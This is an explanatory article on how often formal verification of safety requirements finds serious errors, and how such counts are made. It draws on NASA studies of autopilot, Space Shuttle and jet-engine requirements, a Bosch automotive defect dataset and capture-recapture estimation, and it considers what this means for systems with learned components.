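# How many serious errors formal verification of safety requirements finds in practice, and what this means for AI systems

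## Formal requirements and the errors they can reveal

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system behaves as it should, with software doing most of the reasoning. Engineers apply it to circuits and programs, and they can also apply it earlier, to requirements. These are statements of what a system must or must not do, which a team writes before the design or separately from it. A safety requirement is one whose violation could contribute to an accident. Aircraft, reactors, cars and medical devices all have safety requirements, mostly written in ordinary language.

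Programmers write code to meet the written requirements, and testers base their tests on them, so a wrong requirement is hard to catch. The code meets the requirement and passes the test, but the system still does the wrong thing.

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined how often software errors begin with the requirements. She studied 387 errors found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, whose software was conventional and contained no AI. She classed 209 of them (87 on Voyager, 122 on Galileo) as safety-related because their effects were potentially significant or catastrophic. For each error, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake that introduced it, and the working practices that made that mistake likely. In about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager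 and 47% on Galileo), the software had the right function but performed it incorrectly. In others, it omitted a necessary operation (often a plausibility check on incoming data), had a wrong value in a condition or limit, or interacted incorrectly with another component.

Faults in the interaction between components came mostly from poor communication between teams, typically between software developers and systems engineers. For all other faults, the main human cause was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Errors with no bearing on safety came more often from the design phase.

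These errors survived until late testing on two projects, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest where to look. As one of six guidelines, Lutz recommended using formal specification techniques alongside the ordinary-language text, but she based that advice on the causes of the errors, not on a trial of the method. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements, which limits how much the method can help, because no tool can find contradictions in requirements that nobody wrote. Formal work can expose a missing case within a set of requirements, but it is much less likely to expose a hazard that nobody thought of.

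### One sentence about an autopilot

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, and formalisation is the work of translating a requirement from ordinary language into such a language. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) describes how a NASA team formalised and checked the requirements for ten public test problems. Lockheed Martin Aeronautics modelled the problems on flight-control systems, and each includes a design and a list of requirements in plain English. In one problem, an autopilot must command a safety manoeuvre near dangerous obstacles. The autopilot uses ordinary switching logic and has no learned part.

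The requirement is that exceeding sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when the pilot is not in control and the system is supported and free of failures. A pull-up is an automatic climb away from danger. In her slides, Mavridou, in *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, first gathers the conditions about the pilot and the system into one variable:

`autopilot = !standby & supported & !apfail`

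The exclamation mark means "not" and the ampersand means "and". `standby` is true when the pilot has control, and `apfail` is true when the autopilot has failed. The requirement is to latch a pull-up when the limits are exceeded and the autopilot is active.

It is still not clear what the system must do. In a later talk, *Let's speak FRETish*, Mavridou asks whether this autopilot's response must come every time the conditions hold or only when they become true, and whether it must come instantly or within some time limit. In *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis*, Bourbouh (2019) also asks whether the autopilot has to stay active while the pull-up latches. If the pilot takes over halfway through the climb, the manoeuvre ends under one reading and continues against the pilot's input under another.

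The NASA team used temporal logic to specify one interpretation of a requirement. Temporal logic adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". It treats time as a sequence of discrete steps, such as the cycles of a control computer. Each operator about future steps has a counterpart about past steps.

| Looking forward | Looking back | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | Y p ("yesterday") | p holds one step later (X) or one step earlier (Y) |
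| F p ("eventually") | O p ("once") | p holds at one step or more, the present one included |
| G p ("globally") | H p ("historically") | p holds at every step, the present one included |
| p U q ("until") | p S q ("since") | U: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that. S: q held now or earlier, and p has held at every step after that |

The simplest reading of the pull-up requirement, and the one for which Mavridou gives the formula, is then

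`G((limits & autopilot) => pullup)`

`limits` is true when a sensor limit has been exceeded, `pullup` is true when the autopilot commands the climb, and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The formula means that at every step, if a limit is exceeded and the autopilot is active, the pull-up is on at that same step. The backward-looking version replaces G with H. It suits a monitor that runs aboard the aircraft, because such a monitor can check only what has already happened.

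Suppose instead that the engineers meant to allow the computer one step to react. The vertical bar means "or":

`G((limits & autopilot) => (pullup | X pullup))`

The two formulas look nearly alike, but they part company over four steps of flight:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit exceeded | no | yes | yes | no |
| Autopilot active | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pull-up on | no | no | yes | no |

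This flight exceeds a limit at step 1 and there is no pull-up at that step, so it violates the first formula. It satisfies the second because the pull-up comes at step 2. Whether the delay is harmless depends on how long a step lasts and how far away the ground is, and neither formula includes either quantity.

Both formulas also fail to capture the meaning of "latch". A latched command stays on until something releases it, but here the pull-up ends at step 3, as soon as the readings return to normal, and neither formula forbids this. An analyst might try `pullup U release` on the right-hand side, but would then have to define a release, which the English sentence doesn't do. U is also true only if the release eventually occurs, so the analyst would have unintentionally added a requirement that it occur.

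Mavridou interpreted the sentence in three ways and compared each interpretation with the Lockheed Martin design. The design satisfied none of them. That result alone does not show whether the sentence or the design is wrong.

### How a tool reaches a verdict

A formula that a tool checks in this way is called a property. In model checking, the tool automatically searches all the states that a model of the system can reach for one that breaks the property. Modern checkers usually do this by translating the question into a large logical formula for a solver, rather than visiting the states one at a time. If the search finds a violation, the tool produces a counterexample, a sequence of events like the four steps in the table, which an engineer can replay. If the search is complete and finds no violation, the property holds for every run of the model, which testing cannot establish. The search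 may also run out of time or memory, or involve arithmetic that the solver cannot handle, in which case it doesn't determine whether the property holds.

In theorem proving, a person uses software that checks each step to build a proof that the property follows from the definition of the system. This can cover systems with infinitely many states and very general statements, but it requires much more expert labour. A failed proof attempt is also harder to interpret than a counterexample, because the property may be false or the person may just not have found the right argument.

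Both methods check a model against a formula, so the result is useful only to the extent that the model matches the real system and the formula matches what the system's engineers wanted.

### Where errors surface, and whose they are

An error in the requirements or the design can surface when an analyst formalises the requirements, when a tool checks them against one another, or when a tool checks a design against them. Until someone confirms it, an apparent error is only a finding. It may prove to be a requirement error, such as a contradiction, a gap or a wrong condition. It may be a design error, where the requirement is right and the design breaks it. Or the analyst may have made a mistake in the formula, in which case the finding is not an error in the project. The NASA team's work on the Lockheed Martin problems includes an example of each.

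The analyst's mistake was in formalising a requirement for an autopilot mode called roll hold, which keeps the aircraft at a set bank angle. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the pilot engages the mode, the autopilot must take 30 degrees in the same direction as its target. Mavridou and colleagues' first formula required this response only at the moment the condition became true. They noticed this when they ran a short sequence of values through the simulator in FRET, NASA's tool for writing formal requirements. They had wanted the response at every step where the condition held, so they rewrote the formula. The English requirement had not been wrong on this point, and they left it unchanged.

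Two more requirements for the pull-up autopilot show how a requirement error can arise. When the autopilot is in its TRANSITION state and the pilot is in control, it must go to STANDBY. When it is in TRANSITION, the system is supported and the sensor data are good, it must go to NOMINAL. Each requirement is sensible alone, but if the pilot is in control while the system is supported and the data are good, the autopilot has to enter two states at once. The requirements are still consistent in the weak sense that some flights satisfy both, namely those where the two conditions never coincide. They fail the stronger test of realisability, which requires that some system could satisfy all the requirements for every input the environment may give. Adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement removes the conflict.

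Checking the requirements alone, without a design, is enough to expose this fault. Mavridou and colleagues found it later, while checking the design, when the second sentence failed and the counterexample met the conditions of both sentences. The stage at which an error appears is therefore a poor guide to whether it lies in the requirements or the design. The same design satisfied seven of the autopilot's thirteen requirements and violated six, but at least one of those violations came from a contradiction between requirements, so they don't amount to six design errors.

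The possible design error also concerns roll hold. With the formula corrected and the mode made explicit, the model checker returned a counterexample of two steps, 0.025 seconds apart. The bank angle is zero at the first step and 90 degrees to one side at the second, when roll hold comes on, and the autopilot sets its target to zero instead of 30 degrees to that side. No aeroplane of this kind can roll that fast, so the counterexample alone could reflect a missing assumption about the physics. The team then wrote a new formula, in which the target equals the bank angle one step earlier, and the checker proved it. This means that a steady bank of 45 degrees, which needs no impossible jump, would give a target of 45 degrees instead of the required 30. Mavridou and colleagues "believe" that the design is incomplete or erroneous, based on their reading of the block diagram. How serious such an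 error would be in service is a separate question, which is judged on different scales and is also open to dispute.

### Requirements on a system with AI

Here, an AI safety requirement means a safety requirement on a system that contains a learned or autonomous component, or on that component itself. Where the requirement applies makes a large difference.

A probabilistic requirement can apply to the behaviour of a whole system. Mavridou gives the example of a vehicle that must have a probability above 99% of avoiding collisions with obstacles during a mission. Probabilistic temporal logics can express such requirements. For example, `P<0.01 [F battery_depleted]` means that the probability of the battery ever running flat is below 1%. Writing such a formula is much easier than getting the trustworthy model of the terrain, sensors and learned components needed to check it.

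A formal requirement can also apply to the conventional logic around the learned component. A monitor watches what that component does and hands control to a simpler, trusted function when a limit is near. The standards body ASTM (2021) calls this arrangement run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, and its worked examples include a ground-collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot. The pull-up requirement could apply to such a monitor almost word for word. Because the monitor is ordinary software, the methods described so far need little change, but they would find faults in the monitor rather than in the AI.

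The learned component is the hardest part to specify, though some requirements on it are easy to formalise. Mavridou lists one under which a neural network must output a steering angle between −90 and 90 degrees, which is a plain G formula and excludes only absurd answers. Requirements on perception are harder. One from the same talk is that the network be robust to small changes in the pixels of an image. For a network that labels images, this can be written as the condition that, for a given image x, the network gives the same label to x and to every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. Someone has to choose ε, and the condition covers only images close to those the engineers already have. Fog or an unfamiliar camera angle can change every pixel by far more than ε without changing what is on the road. The condition also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a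 network that consistently labels a pedestrian as a shadow meets it.

The engineers want the network to report a pedestrian whenever there is one, but nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, which is largely why they trained a network. The Lockheed Martin set has a simpler case, a small network with two inputs and one output that comes with a table of correct values. The requirement that the output be within 0.01 of the table is easy to state, but the two model checkers that Mavridou and colleagues tried returned no answer on any of the network's four requirements. A camera network has far more inputs, and there is no such table for scenes it has not yet processed.

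## How a count of serious errors is made

A finding from a formal tool must go through three steps before it counts as a serious error that only formal checking caught. Engineers on the project must confirm that something is wrong. Someone must judge that it could have led to harm or to the loss of a safety function, and someone must then establish that the reviews, simulations and tests missed it. Published counts stop at different steps. One team may report everything its tool flagged, another only what the customer agreed to correct, and both may describe the result as "errors found".

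### From a finding to added yield

The added yield is the number of serious errors that formal checking finds and all the project's other checks miss. It is the number of findings multiplied by three successive proportions:

`added yield = flagged × (confirmed ÷ flagged) × (serious ÷ confirmed) × (missed by all else ÷ serious)`

In an invented example, a tool flags 100 items. The engineers confirm 60 of them, judge 12 of the 60 to be serious, and find that everything else missed 5 of the 12:

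`100 × 60/100 × 12/60 × 5/12 = 5`

The project could truthfully report 100, 60, 12 or 5, depending on what it chose to call an error.

The terms cancel, so a project that has followed every finding to the end doesn't need the formula. It is useful when a study reports only the early steps, but filling in the rest from other sources is risky. For example, *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average. The remaining 43% isn't a reliable estimate of what other checks miss, because it covers defects of every severity, in code and design documents, and leaves out the testing that follows an inspection. The proportion in the formula concerns serious errors of the kinds that a formal tool finds, and reviewers may be much better or worse at finding those.

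One mistake in the requirements can produce many counterexamples, so a team that counts counterexamples will report more errors than a team that counts corrections. Corrections are the safer unit because the project's own engineers had to agree to make them. But engineers sometimes accept that a finding is right and leave the text unchanged because the situation cannot arise in service, so a study has to state how it treats such cases. Confirmation should also come from the people who built the system. Mavridou and colleagues believed from their reading of a diagram that the roll-hold design was wrong, but this remains an unconfirmed finding because the people who built it have not confirmed the error.

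The hardest number to establish is how many serious errors the other checks would have missed. Once a team corrects an error found by formal verification, it can no longer see whether its tests would have found it too. A project can solve this by giving its testers an uncorrected copy without telling them the formal findings, though this takes time and leaves known faults in place for a while. It can also run formal verification last, on a product that has passed all its other checks. Any error found then is certainly one the other checks missed, but the count leaves out errors that formal verification would have found earlier and more cheaply. The simplest method is to ask the engineers whether testing would have caught the error, but they can only give an opinion.

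### Who rates severity, and when

Industries grade severity differently. Civil aviation grades the effect of a failure in five steps, from no safety effect to catastrophic. Car makers grade the likely injuries, and also consider how often the driving situation comes up and whether the driver could keep control. Practice varies within an industry too. *A Light-Weight Defect Classification Scheme for Embedded Automotive Software Development* describes how one automotive company adapted a standard way of classifying defects to its own terminology. Such a scheme helps the company see patterns in its own defects, but makes it harder for others to combine them with another company's.

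A severe-sounding label may also describe the system rather than the error. *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy*, from a NASA research project that examined six systems including the International Space Station, sorts requirement faults into 13 categories tailored to "Critical/Catastrophic High-Risk" systems. One category covers requirements that merely duplicate others, a fault that is hardly catastrophic even in such a system.

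A severity rating made before any code exists is a forecast. For example, to rate the contradiction that sends the pull-up autopilot to STANDBY and NOMINAL at once, the rater has to guess how a programmer would resolve it. If the program checks for the pilot first, the autopilot stands by and no harm follows, but if it checks the sensor data first, the autopilot resumes normal operation while the pilot is flying. Lutz had better evidence for rating the Voyager and Galileo errors, because testers had found them in existing software. Formal work on requirements is meant to be done early, so its severity ratings are mostly forecasts, and a rater who always assumes the worst outcome will rate many errors as serious.

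The choice of rater can bias the count in either direction. An analyst who wants to show that the method works has a reason to rate a finding as more serious than an engineer who would have to reopen a finished document because of it. The ratings are more trustworthy if someone from the project's safety team rates each error without knowing which method found it. If only the analysts rated the errors, the number of serious ones is better read as an upper estimate.

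AI vulnerability-finding, though not formal verification, gives an idea of how much severity ratings can change on review. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview searches source code for security flaws and rates their severity. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported a review by Echo, a supply-chain security vendor. Outside scorers and the software's maintainers had changed 14 of 27 ratings, 13 of them downward. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that, by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical; 1,587 were real and 1,094 kept a high or critical rating. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported that outside security firms agreed with 88.0% of 1,868 ratings by its Claude models, lowered 169 and raised 56. That comparison covers only flaws that Anthropic had reported or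 planned to report, which may partly explain the higher agreement.

### Errors per what?

The number of serious errors needs to be expressed as a rate, because twelve would be a lot in 50 requirements but few in 5,000. Studies can divide by the number of requirements, properties, lines of model or person-hours, but each of these denominators has problems.

Errors per property is the least useful for comparing projects, because the analyst decides how many properties there are. Suppose that an autopilot must sound an alarm (`alarm`) and start a climb (`climb`) whenever a limit is exceeded (`limits`). An analyst can write this as one property:

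`G(limits => (alarm & climb))`

or as two:

`G(limits => alarm)` and `G(limits => climb)`

The two versions have the same meaning, but if the design omits the alarm, the analyst who wrote one property reports a failure in one out of one, and the analyst who wrote two reports a failure in one out of two. Suppose a project has 30 requirements and 3 serious errors. A team that writes one property for each requirement reports one error per 10 properties, while a team that splits each requirement into four reports one per 40, for the same system and the same errors. Analysts can also lower the rate by adding properties that are bound to hold, or raise it by checking several readings of one sentence, as Mavridou did with the pull-up requirement, where all three readings failed.

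Requirements are a steadier unit because the project team usually wrote them before the formal work began. They still vary in size, since the same content may be one paragraph in one document and ten numbered sentences in another. Contradictions complicate the count further because they arise between requirements. A set of 100 requirements contains 4,950 pairs, and a set of 2,000 contains almost two million. A large project may therefore have more contradictions per requirement than a small one, even if its authors were equally careful.

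The number of lines in a model depends heavily on style. Many engineers draw their models as block diagrams, which have no lines of text, and an analyst may remove detail so that a search can finish. Removing detail shortens the model, so the same error gives a higher rate per line.

Person-hours allow the most useful comparison because they are what a manager has to spend, but they depend on the analysts' skill and on which hours the study includes. Some teams count only the time spent running the tool. A full account would also include training, formalisation, repairs to faulty formulas, and the time project engineers spend on false alarms.

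Dividing the hours by the number of serious errors gives the effort per serious error. If the invented project with 100 findings took 600 person-hours, that is 50 hours for each of its 12 serious errors, or 120 hours for each of the 5 that only formal checking found. A manager who already uses reviews and tests and is considering adding formal checking needs the figure of 120. If the engineers spent two hours on each of the 40 findings they rejected, they spent 80 of the 600 hours on false alarms.

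An average like this doesn't show when the team did the work. Most of the effort may go into the first formalisation, after which the team can repeat the checks with little effort whenever someone changes a requirement. If a second round takes 60 hours and finds 3 more serious errors, each of those takes 20 hours, and a study that ended after the first round would have overestimated the hours needed per error. If a team finds no serious errors, the average is undefined, even though the team may have proved that important properties hold in the model.

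### The defects of one car project

The number of errors verification finds is easier to judge if we know roughly how many there were to find. The best available base rate comes from the car industry. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016) analyses 588 defects that engineers at Bosch reported over four and a half years. The project developed a voltage converter, with no AI component, for a mild hybrid car. By the end it had around 2,000 system requirements, and the work of at least 30 people directly depended on them.

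Each kind of defect is the lack of one of the qualities of good requirements listed in IEEE 830, an engineering standard. Reviewers found 509 of the defects when they first reviewed the requirements. The other 79 were found later, and the reports on these also gave the hours spent correcting the requirement and everything that followed from it. The last column below follows from how formal tools work and is not a result of the study.

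| Kind of defect | Total | Late (after requirements review) | Average hours to fix a late one | Could a formal check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 205 | 30 | 12 | Only if it clashes with another requirement or the design |
| Incomplete | 154 | 19 | 17 | Some missing cases, but not missing functions |
| Not modifiable | 75 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Ambiguous | 48 | 7 | 11 | An analyst may notice it during formalisation |
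| Not traceable | 45 | 10 | 4 | No |
| Inconsistent | 31 | 9 | 29 | Yes, if the team has formalised all the requirements involved |
| Not verifiable | 29 | 0 | – | An analyst may notice it during formalisation |
| Not ranked | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |

Seven of the late incorrect requirements had a wrong sign or a wrong comparison, such as "less than" for "greater than". This was the most common kind of error, and formal tools handle it badly. The wrong version is as well formed as the right one, so a tool that checks only that requirement has no basis for flagging it.

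The 154 incomplete requirements are more mixed. In 34 of them, the author forgot to mark that the requirement applied to only some versions of the product. One example is a requirement about a cooling fan that some versions did not have. Another 18 lacked a value in the parameter database, which an ordinary database query could reveal. Ten concerned the state machine, which describes how the converter moves between its modes. Langenfeld and colleagues give the example of a missing condition on a transition, which lets the system make either of two moves. Formal checks are well suited to finding such faults.

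The clearest candidates for an automatic check are the 31 inconsistencies and perhaps the 10 gaps in the state machine, which together make up 7% of all the defects. Adding the 48 ambiguous requirements brings the share to 15%, though this generously assumes that formalisation would expose every one. Some of the incorrect requirements would also have clashed with something else, but the published classes don't show how many.

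Inconsistencies were rare, but reviewers missed 9 of the 31, or 29%, compared with 13% of all other defects. The worst surfaced only in system testing and took 86 hours to fix. It involved 16 requirements in different documents, which set interacting conditions on error signals. People reading one document at a time could easily miss it, while a tool that compares all the requirements at once might catch it. Multiplying average repair times by the numbers of defects suggests that the nine late inconsistencies took about 260 hours to fix, roughly a quarter of the repair time for all late defects.

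Langenfeld and colleagues recommend automatic checks for inconsistency and suggest that the effort of formalisation "might pay off". The repair hours alone are a weak argument for it. The 260 hours come to just under eight minutes for each of the 2,000 requirements, so formalisation would have to take less time than that per requirement to save time overall by preventing these nine defects. The real saving would be smaller, because an inconsistency also takes time to fix when someone finds it early. The case is stronger if the same work catches ambiguities and missing cases, and could be much stronger if one of the errors were dangerous. However, the study does not rate severity, and repair hours are a poor substitute because an error that could destroy the product, such as a wrong sign, may take only minutes to correct.

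The Bosch figures also show that the number of defects a formal check adds depends on what it is compared with. A perfect check for inconsistency would have found nine defects that the requirements review missed. Compared with everything else the project did, it would have added none of the 588 recorded defects, because a defect was recorded only when someone found it. But it could have found defects earlier. Late defects took an average of 3 to 5 hours to fix when engineers found them in further requirements work or design review, and 23 hours when they found them in vehicle tests. The data would not include any error that escaped every check.

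Other projects could have quite different proportions. The Bosch project developed a new product and kept its requirements engineers throughout, which Langenfeld and colleagues think kept the number of inconsistencies low. The engineers also wrote functional requirements so that they could later be translated into formal logic, and formal analysis found some of the 79 late defects, so the project was not entirely without formal methods. The classes are somewhat uncertain, because the classifiers agreed on only 75% of the reports in a test of 16. In an earlier study of two much smaller specifications, which Langenfeld and colleagues cite, about 60% of the defects were missing requirements. The comparable share at Bosch was 26%.

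### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Biologists face a similar problem when they count the animals in a wood. They catch some, mark them, release them and set the traps again. If many of the animals in the second catch are marked, the population is probably small. Software researchers adopted this method, known as capture-recapture, in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The errors are the animals, and the two catches are searches made independently by two people or methods.

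Suppose that a formal check finds 12 serious errors in a set of requirements, a review finds 20, and 6 of these are the same. The review found half of the errors that the formal check found. If it also found half of all the errors there are, its 20 must be half of 40. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

`total = (found formally × found by review) ÷ found by both = 12 × 20 ÷ 6 = 40`

The two methods found 12 + 20 − 6 = 26 different errors, so an estimated 14 are still hidden.

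With such small numbers, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. If the project decides that one of the six shared errors is really two separate errors, the overlap falls to five, the estimate rises to 48 and the number still hidden rises from 14 to 21. Deciding whether a counterexample and a reviewer's comment describe the same fault is often a matter of judgement. The statistician Chapman devised a correction for small samples, which adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

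`(12 + 1) × (20 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) − 1 = 38`

The usual approximate 95% interval around this figure runs from 23 to 53. The two methods have already found 26 errors, so the lower end is impossible, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no remaining errors to about 27. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argue for reporting such intervals because a single number gives less information.

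El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six capture-recapture models in a simulation of two people inspecting code. They varied the inspectors' ability, the difficulty of the defects and the share of difficult ones, and asked which model led to the best decisions about whether to inspect again. Chapman's model did, and it also led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. The result is encouraging for pairs of inspectors who do the same job, but a formal tool and a group of reviewers differ much more from each other, which makes the estimate less reliable.

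The Lincoln–Petersen formula treats every error as equally easy to find. It can cope with one method being better overall than the other, but not with the two being good at different kinds of error. In another invented example, a project has 20 contradictions and 20 wrong values. The formal check is good at contradictions and blind to wrong values, while the review is the better of the two at finding wrong values:

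| | Actual number | Found formally | Found by review | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong values | 20 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| All errors | 40 | 12 | 20 | 3 |

The estimate is now 12 × 20 ÷ 3 = 80, twice the true number. The project team would believe that 51 errors were still hidden, when only 11 were. Estimating the contradictions separately gives 12 × 5 ÷ 3 = 20, which is correct. The wrong values can't be estimated this way, because the formal check found none of them.

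A blind spot shared by both methods has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the project in the first example, with its estimate of 40 errors, also has 60 hazards that nobody wrote a requirement for. Neither method can find them, because both work from the written requirements. The counts of 12, 20 and 6 stay the same, so the estimate is still 40, but the project now has 100 errors. Such gaps do occur. *Using Defect Reports to Build Requirements Knowledge in Product Lines*, which covers two earlier spacecraft in a family with shared flight software, describes requirements that turned out to be missing or wrong when engineers learned something new about the environment or about subtle interactions between subsystems.

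The differences that distort the estimate are often what makes a second method worth having. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that the value of combining techniques depends on how well each one works and on how far their successes depend on one another. A formal check that finds only what reviewers find has no added yield, however many errors it reports. One that finds a different kind of error has a high added yield, but its small overlap with the review makes the estimate of hidden errors too high. Estimating each kind of error separately avoids some of this problem but leaves even fewer errors to work with. When *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) examined these estimates, there was also little evidence on how well they perform in real inspections, because few studies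 had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number.

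## Errors found while writing requirements formally

Translating requirements into a formal language often reveals errors before anyone runs a check. The analyst has to supply details that the English leaves out, which raises questions for the people who wrote the requirements. In several NASA studies from the 1990s, most of the findings came from this process. None of the systems in this section contains AI.

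### What a formula needs and a sentence can omit

In the mid-1990s NASA planned to add satellite navigation (GPS) to the Space Shuttle. In *Formalizing New Navigation Requirements for NASA's Space Shuttle*, Di Vito (1996) describes translating part of the requirements into PVS, a formal language with its own theorem prover. The originals were a mixture of English, tables and pseudo-code, which looks like a program but doesn't run. The design allowed for three receivers, each with a flag to show whether its data were good.

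A line of pseudo-code might set a position to a receiver's reading if the data are good, without mentioning what happens if they aren't. A programmer would take this to mean that the position keeps its old value. In PVS every `IF` needs an `ELSE`, so Di Vito had to choose a value for the other case:

`IF GPS_DG_SF(I) THEN R_GPS(I) ELSE null_position ENDIF`

`I` is the receiver number, `GPS_DG_SF` is the receiver's data-good flag and `R_GPS` is its reading. If the flag is off, the position takes an empty default value.

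Usually the missing case is harmless, because nothing else in the software uses the position while the flag is off. A missing value matters much more when the variable is a flag. For example, one branch might set a position and turn on a flag meaning "this position is current", while the other branch sets neither. When the receiver fails, the flag stays on from the previous cycle, and the shuttle navigates by an old position. Di Vito found omissions of this general kind, where the requirements writer had assumed the values wouldn't matter in one branch, but some variables, such as flags, needed a value in both.

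The whole model had the same demand built into it. Di Vito treated each main function of the software as a mathematical function:

`M : I × S → O × S`

On each run, M takes the inputs (I) and the values stored from the last run (S), and gives the outputs (O) and the new values to store. A mathematical function has a result for every input, so the analyst can't leave a case out. The documents didn't list which values the software needs to store, so Di Vito had to decide this to write M. Documents often omit the starting values too, although he left these out of his model.

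Every quantity also needs a type, which specifies what kind of thing it is and often its range. A receiver number is a whole number from 1 to 3, and a position is three real numbers along named axes. PVS includes a typechecker, which compares each use of a quantity with its declaration. For example, it would report an error if a velocity were used in place of a position, or if a name appeared in one table but not in another.

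### From the text to a question for the engineers

*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps more fully. The team formalised 14 requirements for software that controls a jet engine, working with engineers from Collins Aerospace (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, 2025). The first requirement began, "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied".

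The analysts started by giving a name to each phrase that could be true or false. They wrote the result in FRETISH, a restricted form of English that NASA's tool FRET translates into temporal logic:

`if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)`

FRET accepts this, but the three names are only labels. The analysts next had to replace them with things the controller can measure. They found some of these in 20 test cases the company had supplied, and had to get the rest from the engineers, whom they met for an hour each month over ten months.

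"Control objectives" turned out to mean only three things: how long the engine takes to settle after a change, how far it overshoots and how large an error remains. The English text had listed these after "e.g.", which implied there might be more. "Tracking pilot commands" meant that the pilot's input sets a new thrust and the engine has to reach it. The engineers also supplied a condition missing from the text, that the requirement applies from when the difference between the reference and observed values exceeds one limit until it falls below another.

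In two of the requirements, the controller had to "appropriately switch" between normal operation and a mode that prevents the engine from stalling. "Appropriately" has no formal counterpart, so the analysts had to ask when the switch should happen. After much discussion, they and the engineers based the switch on the difference between the set and measured speeds of one of the engine's shafts.

By the end, the 14 original requirements had 28 more detailed ones beneath them, and much of the detail had come from conversation rather than any existing document. Finally, the engineers checked the formulas for errors and omissions. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that they at first misunderstood some of the text.

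Even after the check, one mismatch remained in the published versions. This is the formal definition of a sensor fault:

`(sensorValue(S) > nominalValue + R) | (sensorValue(S) < nominalValue - R) | (sensorValue(S) = null)`

The formal definition counts a sensor as faulty if its reading is more than R away from the nominal value, or if there is no reading. In the test case behind this definition, the reading is *at most* R per cent away. The engineers may have changed the meaning in a meeting, or one of the two texts may contain a mistake. Either way, a test based on the test case and a proof based on the formula would cover different faults.

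The engineers told Farrell and colleagues that FRET was useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English. The study reports such lessons but doesn't count errors. Some of the 28 additions may have corrected a faulty requirement, while others may have recorded what every engineer on the project already knew. The study therefore explains how formalisation raises questions, but it can't be used to estimate how many errors formalisation finds.

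The 2025 overview also gives no count of errors for the group's work on a mechanical lung ventilator. The analysts formalised 121 requirements from a case study published for a conference, most of them about how the ventilator moves between its modes, but could not express some others in FRETISH. They noticed that the source document didn't explain how a requirement relates to its sub-requirements.

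### The count from the Space Shuttle

Di Vito counted the errors he found. He modelled about 110 of the roughly 1,000 pages in the full request for the GPS change. These pages covered two new functions that select and adjust the satellite data before the existing navigation software uses it. He chose these functions partly because new ones seemed likely to be worth the effort, so the rest of the request may have had fewer errors per page. The finished model had over 3,300 lines, and he revised it repeatedly as the requirements changed.

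He sent all his findings to Loral, the software subcontractor, whose analysts were already reviewing the change. Loral removed those that came from an outsider's misunderstanding and officially submitted the rest to the project's requirements inspections, where each valid issue received a severity level. Over three inspections, 86 issues reached this stage.

| Severity | Meaning | Issues |
|---|---|---|
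| High major | Loral cannot implement the requirement | 1 |
| Low major | The requirement doesn't correctly reflect its author's intent | 10 |
| High minor | A supporting requirement is wrong or confusing | 65 |
| Low minor | The documentation needs a small change | 10 |

The project's own analysts accepted all 86 issues as real, but Di Vito doesn't say how many findings there were before their review, so we can't tell what share Loral rejected or how much of its time they took. Many of the 86 were still unresolved in the next revision of the text, where Di Vito avoided counting them again, so 86 is not the number of corrections.

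There was about one major issue for every ten pages, which is a lot for software that, he notes, was generally considered exemplary. However, the scale measures trouble for the developers, not danger to the crew. The single issue in the top grade was arguably among the least dangerous, because a programmer who can't implement a requirement has to go back and ask about it. The ten in the next grade are more worrying, because a programmer could have implemented those requirements as written, and the shuttle would then have done something its designers didn't intend. Some of those ten may have been serious errors, but we can't tell from the study how many.

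Most of the other issues were clerical. Of the 86 issues, 72 concerned inconsistent interfaces, such as an input missing from a table, a mismatch between two tables or a wrong name. The number of new issues rose from 35 at the first inspection to 43 at the second, then fell to 8 at the third, and none of those 8 was major. The drop is consistent with the text improving, but the analyst may also have been running out of issues that this method can find.

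NASA ran other pilot studies on the Shuttle, covering changes for docking with the Mir space station, the procedure for aborting a flight after three engines fail, and the choice of which small jets to fire when turning. Di Vito names these studies but doesn't say how many errors they found. In *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues cite the Shuttle studies by Crow and Di Vito as evidence that formal methods find "important and subtle errors". They give no numbers for those studies either, but they do give figures for three of their own.

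### Three studies of fault protection

Fault protection is the software that detects when part of a spacecraft has failed and selects a response. It runs only after something has gone wrong, so an error in it can make a failure worse. Easterbrook and colleagues applied formal methods to the fault-protection requirements of the International Space Station, in two studies, and to those of Cassini, a probe NASA was preparing to send to Saturn. Small teams of researchers from outside the projects did the work while the projects' own analysts were still changing the requirements.

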